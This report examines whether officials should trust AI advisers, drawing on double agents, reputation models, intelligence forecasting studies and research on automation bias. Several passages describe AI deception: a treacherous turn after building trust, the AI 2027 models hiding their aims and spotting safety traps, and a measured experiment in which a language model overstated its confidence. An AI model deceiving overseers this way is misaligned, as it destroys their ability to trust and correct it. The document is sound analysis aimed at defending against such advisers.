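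Garbo did this again on D-Day. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, the Allied command let him try to warn the Germans that the invasion force was on its way. The German radio operators in Madrid didn't answer until later that morning, when the warning could no longer help them, and Garbo complained bitterly about their negligence. On 9 June he used the credibility he had gained to argue, in a transmission of about two hours, that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais, from an army group in south-east England that was largely fictitious.

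The message reached Hitler's headquarters, and the Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks while the Allies built up their position in Normandy. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Garbo, because other double agents told the same story, fake radio traffic supported it, and many German commanders had already expected an attack near Calais. It is clearer that his false report did his reputation little harm. The deception planners supplied the excuse that the Allies had dropped the Calais plan and sent the troops to Normandy because the "diversion" there had gone so well. In July the Germans told him he had won the Iron Cross.

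Unlike the listener in the illustration, his handlers could compare his reports with those of other agents and with aerial reconnaissance. But the British controlled the other German agents in the country and arranged much of what there was to see and overhear. Germany had run a similar operation. Ettinger and Jehiel recount that the Germans took over the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept its radios transmitting to Moscow. At first they sent accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would still trust the network at a decisive moment.

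### When reputation keeps an adviser honest

Some opportunists don't find it worthwhile to exploit their reputation. In the early 1990s, Archibald Cox Jr., an executive at the investment bank First Boston, broke a promise to pay high bonuses, and many key staff left for its rival Merrill Lynch. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) use this case in *A Reputation for Honesty* to introduce a model of what a reputation for keeping one's word is worth.

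In the paper's main example, a firm deals with a new customer each period. It privately learns its costs, then announces whether it will deliver high or low quality. Later customers can see whether it kept its word. An honest firm always does, while an opportunistic one may announce anything and deliver anything. A reputation for honesty is more useful to the firm than one for high quality, because an honest firm can announce low quality when high quality would lose money. An adviser known for honesty is likewise free to say "I don't know".

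Honesty doesn't always bring this reward. If customers suspect that opportunists are especially likely to promise high quality, an honest firm that promises it will look suspicious too. The firm may do better to promise low quality, and customers then never see evidence against their suspicion. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about what the firm is able to do solves this problem. Suppose the firm can occasionally deliver only high quality, and occasionally only low quality. Honest firms will then sometimes make each possible announcement, so no announcement can count very heavily against them. Each time the firm keeps a promise that a customer disbelieved, later customers trust the firm more, so customers can disbelieve promises it keeps only a limited number of times. A sufficiently patient firm is therefore sure of a high average payoff.

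This result is about promises, where the speaker controls whether the statement comes true, but an adviser doesn't control most of what it forecasts. The theorem also guarantees the reward to both kinds of firm, but it doesn't guarantee that an opportunist will always be honest. It assumes that the game goes on indefinitely and that no single period can be worth more than a fixed amount.

That last assumption matters a great deal for an adviser like Agent-5, because reputation restrains an adviser only while it expects to keep needing people's trust. Suppose that each week of trust is worth 1 to it, and that it values each week 99% as much as the one before. All its future weeks of trust are then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 today, so it will turn down a betrayal worth 50 and accept one worth 500. If it values each week 99.9% as much as the one before, trust is worth 1,000, and it will turn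 down the 500 as well. So patience makes it more honest when the reward for betrayal comes only once. But if betrayal brings permanent power worth 2 a week, that power is worth 200 to the less patient adviser and 2,000 to the more patient one, so both will betray.

Concern for reputation can also distort an honest adviser's advice. A good scientist who sees something very surprising early in her career may keep it to herself until she has published safer results, because people might dismiss her as a crank. An honest AI would have a similar reason to withhold a warning that is correct but sounds implausible.

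### AI and the treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He coined the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to pursue its own aims and stops cooperating. A clever enough unfriendly AI would realise that it can get people to release it by behaving well, so good behaviour in tests doesn't show that it will behave well afterwards. Bostrom imagines a long period in which smarter AIs cause fewer accidents. People conclude from this that smarter AIs are safer, but the pattern fails once an AI is smart enough to cooperate until it is strong enough to pursue its own aims.

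Clumsier AIs with bad aims may well come first and give themselves away, like the impatient AIs in the example about quiet weeks, but this only helps if people respond properly. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain catches Agent-4, then applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without changing its aims. Current models can sometimes detect when someone is testing them, which weakens the evidence from tests even if the models have no long-term plan.

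*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) reports an experiment on a smaller deception that AIs could practise today, overstating their confidence so that people rely on them. It models a user who has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which is laborious but always works, or have an AI agent try it for a fee that is less than her labour is worth. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. It earns its fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she sees how well it does only on the tasks she gives it.

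Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without losing her trust and would start to do so. When the user trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, it claims high confidence on every task. When one failure might lose it the next job and it cares enough about that job, it exaggerates only some of the time, and more often the more she trusts it. A good reputation therefore makes its reports less informative.

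Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. They tried 100 combinations of how much the user trusted it and how much the current fee mattered compared with the next one. On average, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances on the others. Its choices were consistent with its own estimates of what each report would earn, but those estimates were too low. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, when she was certain to, so a model that predicted her behavior more accurately would have exaggerated more.

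In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and had to estimate how likely it was to be right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and it was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

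The researchers also calculated that if the model behaved as it did in the first test, a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how the model exaggerates would recover less than a third of this loss, because the model gives the same report for many tasks it can do and many it can't, so she still couldn't tell them apart. If all agents exaggerated like this one, a trusting user would be better off without an agent unless at least 64% of them were of the more able kind. Even if all of them were, she would lose 36% of the possible gains.

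The user in these calculations was a mathematical rule. The game had only two rounds and gave the model an explicit reason to exaggerate. The experiment shows that a model can distort its reports when it gains by doing so. It doesn't show a deployed AI building people's trust over months in order to betray it. That remains a prediction based on theory and on what people like Garbo have done.

### Limiting the stakes

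Because a patient enemy waits for a large stake, the listener can try not to offer one. In the two-round illustration, he could cap the second stake at just under 2, say 1.9. An enemy would then lie in the first round, because waiting would earn it only 0.9. The listener would lose 1 and never trust it again. Without the cap, he would gain 1 from an enemy and then lose 10.

If the adviser is a friend, the cap takes away most of the listener's gain. Without the cap, he gains 1 + 10 = 11 from a friend and loses 9 to an enemy, so at a 60% chance of a friend he gains 3 on average. With the cap, he gains 2.9 from a friend and loses 1 to an enemy, for an average gain of 1.34. He gives up more than half of his expected gain to reduce his worst loss from 9 to 1. This makes more sense when a betrayal does more harm than honest advice does good. If a lie on the large question lost him more than about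 14, and honest advice still gained him 10, he would do better with the cap than by following the adviser on both questions.

Hiding the stakes from the adviser works better, when possible. Suppose the adviser can't tell which of the two questions is worth 1 and which is worth 10. Each is worth 5.5 on average, so an enemy gains 5.5 by lying at once and nothing by waiting. It therefore lies in the first round, and half the time that lie is about the small question. The listener's average gain rises from 3 to 4.4, and he still gets a friend's full help. Safety researchers try something similar when they set traps that look like real opportunities to misbehave. But an adviser usually needs the details of a question to answer it well, and those details tend to reveal how much depends on the answer. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognises the traps because they are shorter and simpler than its everyday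 work.

The listener could also start with a small stake and raise it gradually. If the stake doubles each round, to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an enemy ends up with 1 whenever it chooses to lie, because it loses 1 less in the honest rounds before the lie than it gains from the lie. If the stake grows more slowly, the enemy does best to lie at once. With growth of 90% a round, the stake would pass 10 in the fifth round, and any enemy would already have exposed itself by lying in the first round, when the stake was 1.

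This depends on the truth hurting the enemy as much as a lie would have helped it. If the enemy loses nothing by being honest, it gains by waiting whenever the next stake is larger than the present one, however slowly the stakes rise. Garbo lost almost nothing by reporting the truth because he reported it too late to be useful. Agent-5 may do even better, since it gains more autonomy from each honest success and the official never reaches a stage at which an enemy would rather lie than wait. The official can still keep the stakes low enough that he could survive a betrayal. For OpenBrain's Committee, that would have meant doing without Agent-5's help in the arms race while DeepCent was only a few months behind.

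## How officials have treated accurate forecasters and intelligence analysts

The US intelligence agencies had an apparently accurate source of forecasts for about ten years and made almost no use of it. Officials may therefore not come to trust an adviser that keeps being right, although this report has so far assumed that they will.

### A market that few analysts cited

In 2010 the office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, which funds experimental research for US intelligence agencies, opened a prediction market on a classified network. Intelligence staff traded shares in events, using points instead of money. For example, a share might be worth one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date, so a price of 0.60 implied about a 60% chance of a test by then. Some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, and a later study found the market more accurate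 than the agencies' written reports.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, asked people who knew the market why it had so little effect. One estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished assessments in its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took charge of the market for a while, then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service fell outside their research mission, and the funding ended in 2020.

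From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, a competition in which teams of researchers tried to get the best forecasts from polls where people stated probabilities directly. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams, and gave extra weight to those with the best records, the superforecasters. The agencies passed its training material on to their analysts, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use such polls in a finished report.

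There were 25 interviews. The median interviewee had spent 12 years in government, and their jobs ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. Samotin and colleagues sorted the answers under five obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gained nothing professionally by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
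| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers didn't see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy, or ignorance of it | 48% | People didn't know the forecasts' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time for a new tool |
| Opacity | 8% | People distrusted a method they couldn't follow |

The politics were partly about status and blame. One interviewee thought a prediction market threatened the hierarchy because it gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior analyst's. Another suspected that middle managers feared a system that would record their mistakes. An analyst who never used the market admitted he had assumed its participants were people "who were bored" and had no real job.

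These percentages are less reliable than they look. They come from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, and Samotin and colleagues counted an obstacle whenever any one of the three researchers thought an answer touched on it. They found most interviewees through their own contacts with forecasting projects, so the group was probably friendlier to forecasting than intelligence staff in general. Two people (8%) mentioned opacity, and more might have complained about it if more had tried to use the forecasts.

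Still, the interviews suggest two reasons why a good record might fail to earn deference. People may not know about the record, which would be easy to fix. Or they may not be interested, which is harder to fix because a better record wouldn't help. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That can't be true of all of them, since a government that would call up its reservists if the chance of war were above 30% needs to know which figure is right. But many officials may never have worked out their own threshold, in which case neither figure would help them decide.

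Samotin and colleagues also asked what information should accompany a crowd's forecast in an intelligence report. Most of the answers they describe were about how the method worked or who was in the crowd, and only one interviewee asked how accurate earlier forecasts had been. Another thought a few stories about forecasts that had helped a senior official would win over more analysts than any rigorous study of accuracy. He may well be right about how people decide whom to trust, but anyone choosing stories from thousands of forecasts can always pick out a few impressive ones, as the swindler with the stock tips did.

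### Was the market more accurate?

The claim that the market beat the reports is based on a study published in 2018, so for most of the time the market ran, analysts had no published comparison of the two. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 41 intelligence reports, which the agencies regarded as some of their best work, and turned statements in them into 99 questions for the market. The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports read them and estimated the probabilities they implied.

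The market assigned an average probability of 69.8% to what actually happened, compared with 58.4% for the reports as the five readers understood them. The market could use later news, since Stastny and Lehner posted the questions 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was smallest on the questions with the longest delays, where later news should have helped it most. The market also stayed ahead when the readers updated the reports' forecasts to account for recent events.

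Neither source was well calibrated. Of the events to which the reports seemed to give a probability of around 70%, a third happened. The market gave only 15 events a probability of around 70%, and 27% of them happened. An official who believed either source's probabilities would have expected far more upheaval than there was.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and concluded that they don't settle which source was better. The five readers had also written down their own forecasts before opening each report. Those forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188. When the same readers tried to extract forecasts from the reports, their score worsened to 0.252. Mandel thinks they probably had trouble working out what the experts meant. The alternative is that the government's chosen experts were worse forecasters than five colleagues who knew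 less about the subject. Readers who forecast well themselves also seemed to find better forecasts in the reports, which suggests that their own opinions influenced what they extracted.

People in the market also choose which questions to answer and when, while analysts have to answer what policymakers ask, often by a deadline. To address this, Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. He adds that this would be simple if the agencies allowed it more often.

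Mandel's objection is a good defence of the analysts, but it is less comforting for the officials who read their reports. Like the five readers, an official has to guess how likely the analysts think something is. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people had read up on, their estimates of what the report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. Even if the analysts had made an excellent forecast, much of it was lost before it could help anyone.

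The reports did seem to improve the readers' own forecasts. Readers could revise these after finishing each report, and their average Brier score improved to 0.150. Usually they moved towards what the report implied. In 37 cases they moved the other way, and in 32 of those they became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner think these readers learned something from the report's analysis but drew a different conclusion from it than its authors did. Thinking about the question a second time may also have been enough. The cases are few, but they are an example of people doing well by using an expert's reasons without adopting the expert's judgment, as defenders of the total evidence view recommend.

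### Good analysts whose record nobody sees

A Canadian study gives the analysts more credit. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. These analysts attached numbers to their forecasts, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. With the three parts of the Brier score introduced earlier, the result is

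0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

An analyst who knew only how often the events happened overall would have had an error score of 0.240. The Canadian analysts eliminated most of that error by distinguishing the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

If anything, the analysts were underconfident. Their forecasts would have been better calibrated if readers had treated a stated 75% as 90%, and a stated 90% as certain. They were most cautious about difficult questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest analysts are cautious because they have to defend every judgment to managers and sceptical readers, who remember mistakes.

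The score isn't directly comparable with results from forecasting tournaments, because nobody else answered the same questions and some were easy. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts that were too vague to score. When they included these, treating the vaguest as a 50% chance, the score was still below 0.10.

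These analysts had the kind of record that ought to earn an official's trust. But their office included the numbers only in internal drafts and removed them from the reports that went to the government, so officials couldn't work out from the reports how often the team was right. According to Mandel and Barnes, intelligence organisations seldom keep track of their accuracy at all. Any trust that officials had in the team must have come from something else, such as its reputation among colleagues or the quality of its explanations.

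### Amateurs, analysts and the invasion of Ukraine

The best-known claim about intelligence analysts' accuracy is that superforecasters beat them by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret information. The claim comes from a 2013 *Washington Post* report that named no source. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article from a Washington think tank, traces it to an unpublished study that found a gap of about 35% between amateur forecasters and analysts. However, the study used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts, weighting each person by past accuracy. The analysts' forecasts were combined through a prediction market, where the weight of an opinion depends on how confident its holder is at the time. A fairer comparison gave the amateurs a 10% lead, which could have been chance. The amateurs also included many ordinary forecasters, so the study never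 compared superforecasters alone with analysts.

Even a draw would mean that people with a search engine could match professionals with access to secrets, though secrets clearly help on some questions.

IFP recounts that US intelligence called the risk of Russia invading Ukraine notable in early December 2021 and later very high. Users of the public forecasting platform Metaculus didn't put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022, the month of the invasion. On 18 February, days before the fighting around Kyiv began, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

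The American officials had better information, but they had already made their conclusion public, so the forecasters could have adopted it. They chose to discount it. Several European governments did the same, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Some caution was reasonable, since the governments couldn't inspect the sources and the same agencies had been badly wrong about a similar question, but it led them to the wrong answer. US intelligence then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. An adviser with privileged information can correctly predict that a war will start and still misjudge its course, so someone who trusted the agencies more after 24 February would have been misled about how the war would go.

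One case can't show that analysts are generally better than public forecasters, just as one Metaculus user's unusually early warning about COVID-19 can't show that Metaculus is generally better than epidemiologists. IFP itself estimates that the very best forecasters have an advantage of perhaps 10% over experts with no training in probabilities, so an official who ignored the prediction market may have lost less than its supporters believe. The market's lead over the reports is also disputed, which makes the case weaker evidence than it first appears that officials disregard a clearly better source.

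### How officials handle probabilities

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought readers would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story and measures how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. The researchers rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to the coarser categories that intelligence analysts use, such as seven standard phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so it had removed useful information.

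Many officials still prefer to express likelihood in words rather than numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Recommendations can be just as vague. When General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Obama that they offered "the best prospect for success". The phrase doesn't specify how likely success was. If the extra troops raised the chance of success from 10% to 15%, McChrystal's statement would be true, but Obama might still have had good reason to refuse.

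*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested how 407 national security professionals and about 3,000 members of the public responded to probabilities. Participants read descriptions of possible actions, with the chances stated either in numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to approve a risky action and keener to collect more information first. Critics of numbers usually argue the opposite, that numbers make a guess look scientific and so lead officials to take more risks. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. These were responses to a survey, and real decisions involve colleagues, politics and much more time. Within those limits, the results suggest that officials would be safer asking an adviser for probabilities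 than for a verdict, and shouldn't rely on their own probabilities to check the adviser's.

A much larger survey shows how poor those probabilities can be. Jeffrey Friedman, who also took part in the interviews about the prediction market, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four military colleges. These participants came from more than forty countries that belong to NATO or work with it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that when they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 58% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

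The statements the officials thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out what they knew, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. They also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers should have added up to 100% or slightly less, but they added up to 110%.

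Most of the questions were about present facts, and the officials answered quickly, so the survey measures first impressions rather than a ministry's considered judgment. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later conclusions, and that in a crisis there may be no time for anything else. Analysts who write for sceptical managers, like the Canadians, can even end up underconfident.

This kind of overconfidence should make officials defer too little. Suppose an official and his adviser disagree about a yes/no question. The adviser is right 90% of the time, and the official believes that he is too. He therefore thinks each of them is equally likely to be right, and sees no reason to change his mind. If he is really right only 60% of the time, like the official in the earlier example, the adviser will be right in 86% of their disagreements. The official could know the adviser's record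 perfectly and still ignore it, because he has never seen a record of his own accuracy.

Officials did slightly better after learning how overconfident earlier participants had been. Friedman gave a random half of some groups an explanation of this that took about two minutes to read. Those officials averaged a better Brier score than the others (0.274 compared with 0.291), almost entirely because they were less certain. The gain was large for two minutes' reading, but they would still have scored better by answering 50% every time. Nobody tested them again later, so the effect may have worn off within the day.

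### What an AI adviser would change

Samotin and colleagues expected AI tools to meet many of the same obstacles as the prediction market. They finished their article in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and were thinking of algorithms whose output an analyst would cite in a report. An adviser that officials can talk to differs in ways that are relevant to nearly all of the complaints made by the article's interviewees.

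The prediction market produced a percentage for a question that somebody else had written. One interviewee found such forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant", and another said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. According to a superforecaster whom IFP quotes, Dominic Cummings, who was chief adviser to the British prime minister during the pandemic, found forecasts less useful than explanations of how the virus spread and what the government could do about it. An AI can answer an official's own question in seconds, explain the answer and then help the official choose a course of action that suits his aims. He could use the explanation even if it was not the real basis for the AI's forecast.

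An AI adviser would also avoid much of the bureaucracy. The prediction market's forecasts could reach a minister only if an analyst put them in a report, and analysts had reasons not to. Interviewees thought the market needed a senior "champion" who could demand the forecasts and pay for them. An AI adviser can win over senior officials directly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Cabinet officials talk to Agent-5 themselves, and those who refuse fall behind their rivals. Career incentives, which discouraged analysts from using the prediction market, would then encourage officials to use the AI.

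None of these advantages requires the AI to be more accurate than the market. An AI that forecast somewhat worse but explained itself well might have more influence in its first month than the market had in ten years. This makes it more plausible that officials would come to depend on an AI adviser, as in the story of Agent-5, but less plausible that its forecasting record would be the main reason. They would judge it by their own experience of getting useful help, which is harder to score than forecasts and easier for the adviser to influence.

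Some obstacles would remain. An AI could advise on secret matters only if the agencies that hold the secret information agreed to give it access. Middle managers who feared a record of their mistakes would presumably also dislike a system that stored its advice alongside what they did instead. Officials who want different things would still disagree after the AI gave them all the same forecast. Their overconfidence would also be an obstacle, at least at first, because a well-calibrated adviser often has to say 60%, and an official who is used to colleagues saying 90% may think it knows less than they do.

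That last obstacle might soon disappear. An AI that talked to an official every day could keep score of his predictions as well as its own and show him the results. Friedman's survey suggests that most officials would learn they are wrong far more often than they think, and they would be right to defer more on the kinds of questions that were scored. A misaligned adviser could show them equally accurate results, and would have good reason to, because they would then defer to it more.

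Sixty percent of the interviewees also wanted a rule requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. One thought this would bring disputes into the open and stop people from picking only the evidence they liked. Another feared that analysts would treat it as a formality. With an AI adviser, the same rule would require a justification only from people who disagreed with it. A fairer version would also require those who follow the AI to give a reason that doesn't come from it.

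### Governments and AI forecasts today

Some governments are still trying to use forecasters. The British intelligence community has run its own crowd forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, which Samotin and colleagues suggest comparing with the American market. Mantic, a British start-up that builds AI forecasters, has reportedly done work for the British government. There seems to be no public evidence that an AI forecast has changed a government decision, but this is only weak evidence that none has, since governments rarely publish the advice they act on, and an official who privately asks a chatbot leaves even less of a record.

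A contract or a large number of users wouldn't show whether an AI adviser changes officials' decisions. The prediction market had 4,300 participants, but its forecasts hardly ever reached a finished report. A better test would adapt the method of Stastny and Lehner, who had five readers write down their own probabilities before and after reading each report. An official could record what he intends to do, read the AI's forecast, and then record his decision. After a few dozen decisions, his department would know how often the AI changed his mind. To find out whether the changes were for the better, it would have to withhold the forecast in some randomly chosen cases and compare the results, but for most large decisions there would be too few cases to compare.

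## How success changes reliance and weakens checking

Researchers have run similar before-and-after tests on volunteers. Someone who starts out checking an adviser might end up accepting whatever it recommends, and the experiments cover most of the steps in that change. Each experiment covers only one step, and most take less than an hour.

### Hits, misses and first impressions

People give weight to what an AI says before it has any record with them. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 Americans to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A supposed AI fact-checker then called each statement true or false, and participants could change their ratings. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Even when it gave no explanation, more than half of participants moved their ratings towards its verdict. They didn't learn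 which verdicts were right until the end, so the AI hadn't earned this trust by being accurate.

Once people see results, their trust usually falls faster than it rises. In the older research that Sergeeva and colleagues review, an adviser needs many good suggestions to gain a reputation and only a couple of bad ones to lose it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

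This can be rational. The more accurate an adviser is supposed to be, the more each mistake should count against it. When the official was trying to tell an 80% adviser from a 70% one, a wrong call should have lowered the odds that he had the better adviser about as much as three right calls raised them. If he were choosing between 99% and 90%, one wrong call should cancel about 24 right ones.

A quick loss of trust protects people only from mistakes they notice. It hurts an honest adviser that answers hard questions with clear outcomes, but not one that lies only where nobody can check. People also find it hard to ignore an adviser they have stopped trusting. In studies of number estimates, advice people considered perfect shifted their final answer by almost 50%, and advice they considered bad still shifted it by about 10%. Reputations change even when no outcomes are available, because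 people judge advice by how plausible it sounds. This probably matters most for recommendations, which are harder to score than forecasts.

Early experiences with an AI system seem to count for more than later ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it afterwards. If officials first try an AI on easy questions, they might therefore rely on it more for hard ones than its accuracy justifies.

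### Shared reasons and shared decisions

When outcomes take time to appear, people can still ask whether they agree with an adviser's decisions, its reasons, or both. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of agreement matters more to 121 people in the US and Britain. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation.

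Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who valued friends above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care, and another recommended it because it would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants were then asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. 40% of their choices went to the adviser that shared their values but opposed their decision, 31% to the one that agreed with them on both, and 29% to the one that shared only their decision.

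So agreement with the reasons mattered more to people than agreement with the decision, but only when they were choosing whom to ask. When they considered using the same advisers for new tasks, this preference faded and they did not reliably prefer any one adviser. They also refused to use any of the advisers 12% of the time for advice, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf.

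The participants never found out whether any advice had worked, so the experiment doesn't show how success would have changed their choices. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some people who chose the "opposing" adviser may have agreed with it. Still, the result suggests that an adviser can contradict someone and remain attractive if it appeals to the right values. A misaligned adviser could use this by presenting the option that suits it as the one an official's principles require. The participants' reluctance to let an AI act for them would offer some protection, but not if officials nearly always accept the adviser's recommendations.

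### When nothing seems to go wrong

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the classic experiment on how an automated system's steady performance affects people's attention, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In a flight simulator, 40 people steered an aircraft and managed its fuel for four 30-minute sessions. An automated system monitored for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

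After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the changeable system caught about four fifths. Some of the steady systems were consistently poor, so people seem to have relaxed because the system was predictable, not only because it was good. They relaxed only when they had other tasks to do. When watching for malfunctions was their sole task, they did it very well, however reliable the system was.

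An official who makes dozens of decisions a week is in the same position as the busy participants. He will give less attention to whatever hasn't surprised him lately, and that will probably include an adviser that always performs well.

Researchers call the general tendency automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search software for security flaws, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favourably.

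Checking less after a run of correct answers is sometimes sensible. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of mistakes, and each mistake that slips through wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if the adviser gets more than one answer in 48 wrong. If a user initially considers every error rate equally likely, then after n correct answers in a row he should expect the next to be wrong with probability 1/(n + 2). He should therefore stop checking after 47 correct answers in a row. If an undetected mistake would waste a thousand hours instead of ten, he should keep checking for about 4,800. A user who learned on small questions that checking isn't worth the time may also skip it on large ones, where it is still worthwhile.

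Checking less also distorts what a user learns about the adviser. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5% of the time and he checks one answer in five. In 500 answers it will make 25 mistakes, of which he will check about five and catch four. If he counts every other answer as a success, the adviser will seem to be right 99.2% of the time, which gives him a reason to check even less. He can avoid this by counting only the 100 answers he checked, which would put its accuracy at 96%, close to the true 95%.

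### Losing the skill to check

A user who accepts an AI's answers for months without checking them may get worse at checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the details. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of their colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

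Once the centres had the AI, they chose at random which colonoscopies would use it, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news site. Doctors were therefore probably not saving the easier patients for the AI. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI arrived, so a change in the patients or the season may have affected the results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. The rate fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected, but if a centre's rate was unusually high for three months by chance, it would tend to fall afterwards anyway.

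A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was taken away |
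| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. They seem to have kept part of that gain afterwards, but almost all of what they kept disappears when the analysis adjusts for which of them did the later colonoscopies. This suggests that the AI improved their results without improving their own skill. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include a loss of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the loss in the Polish study.

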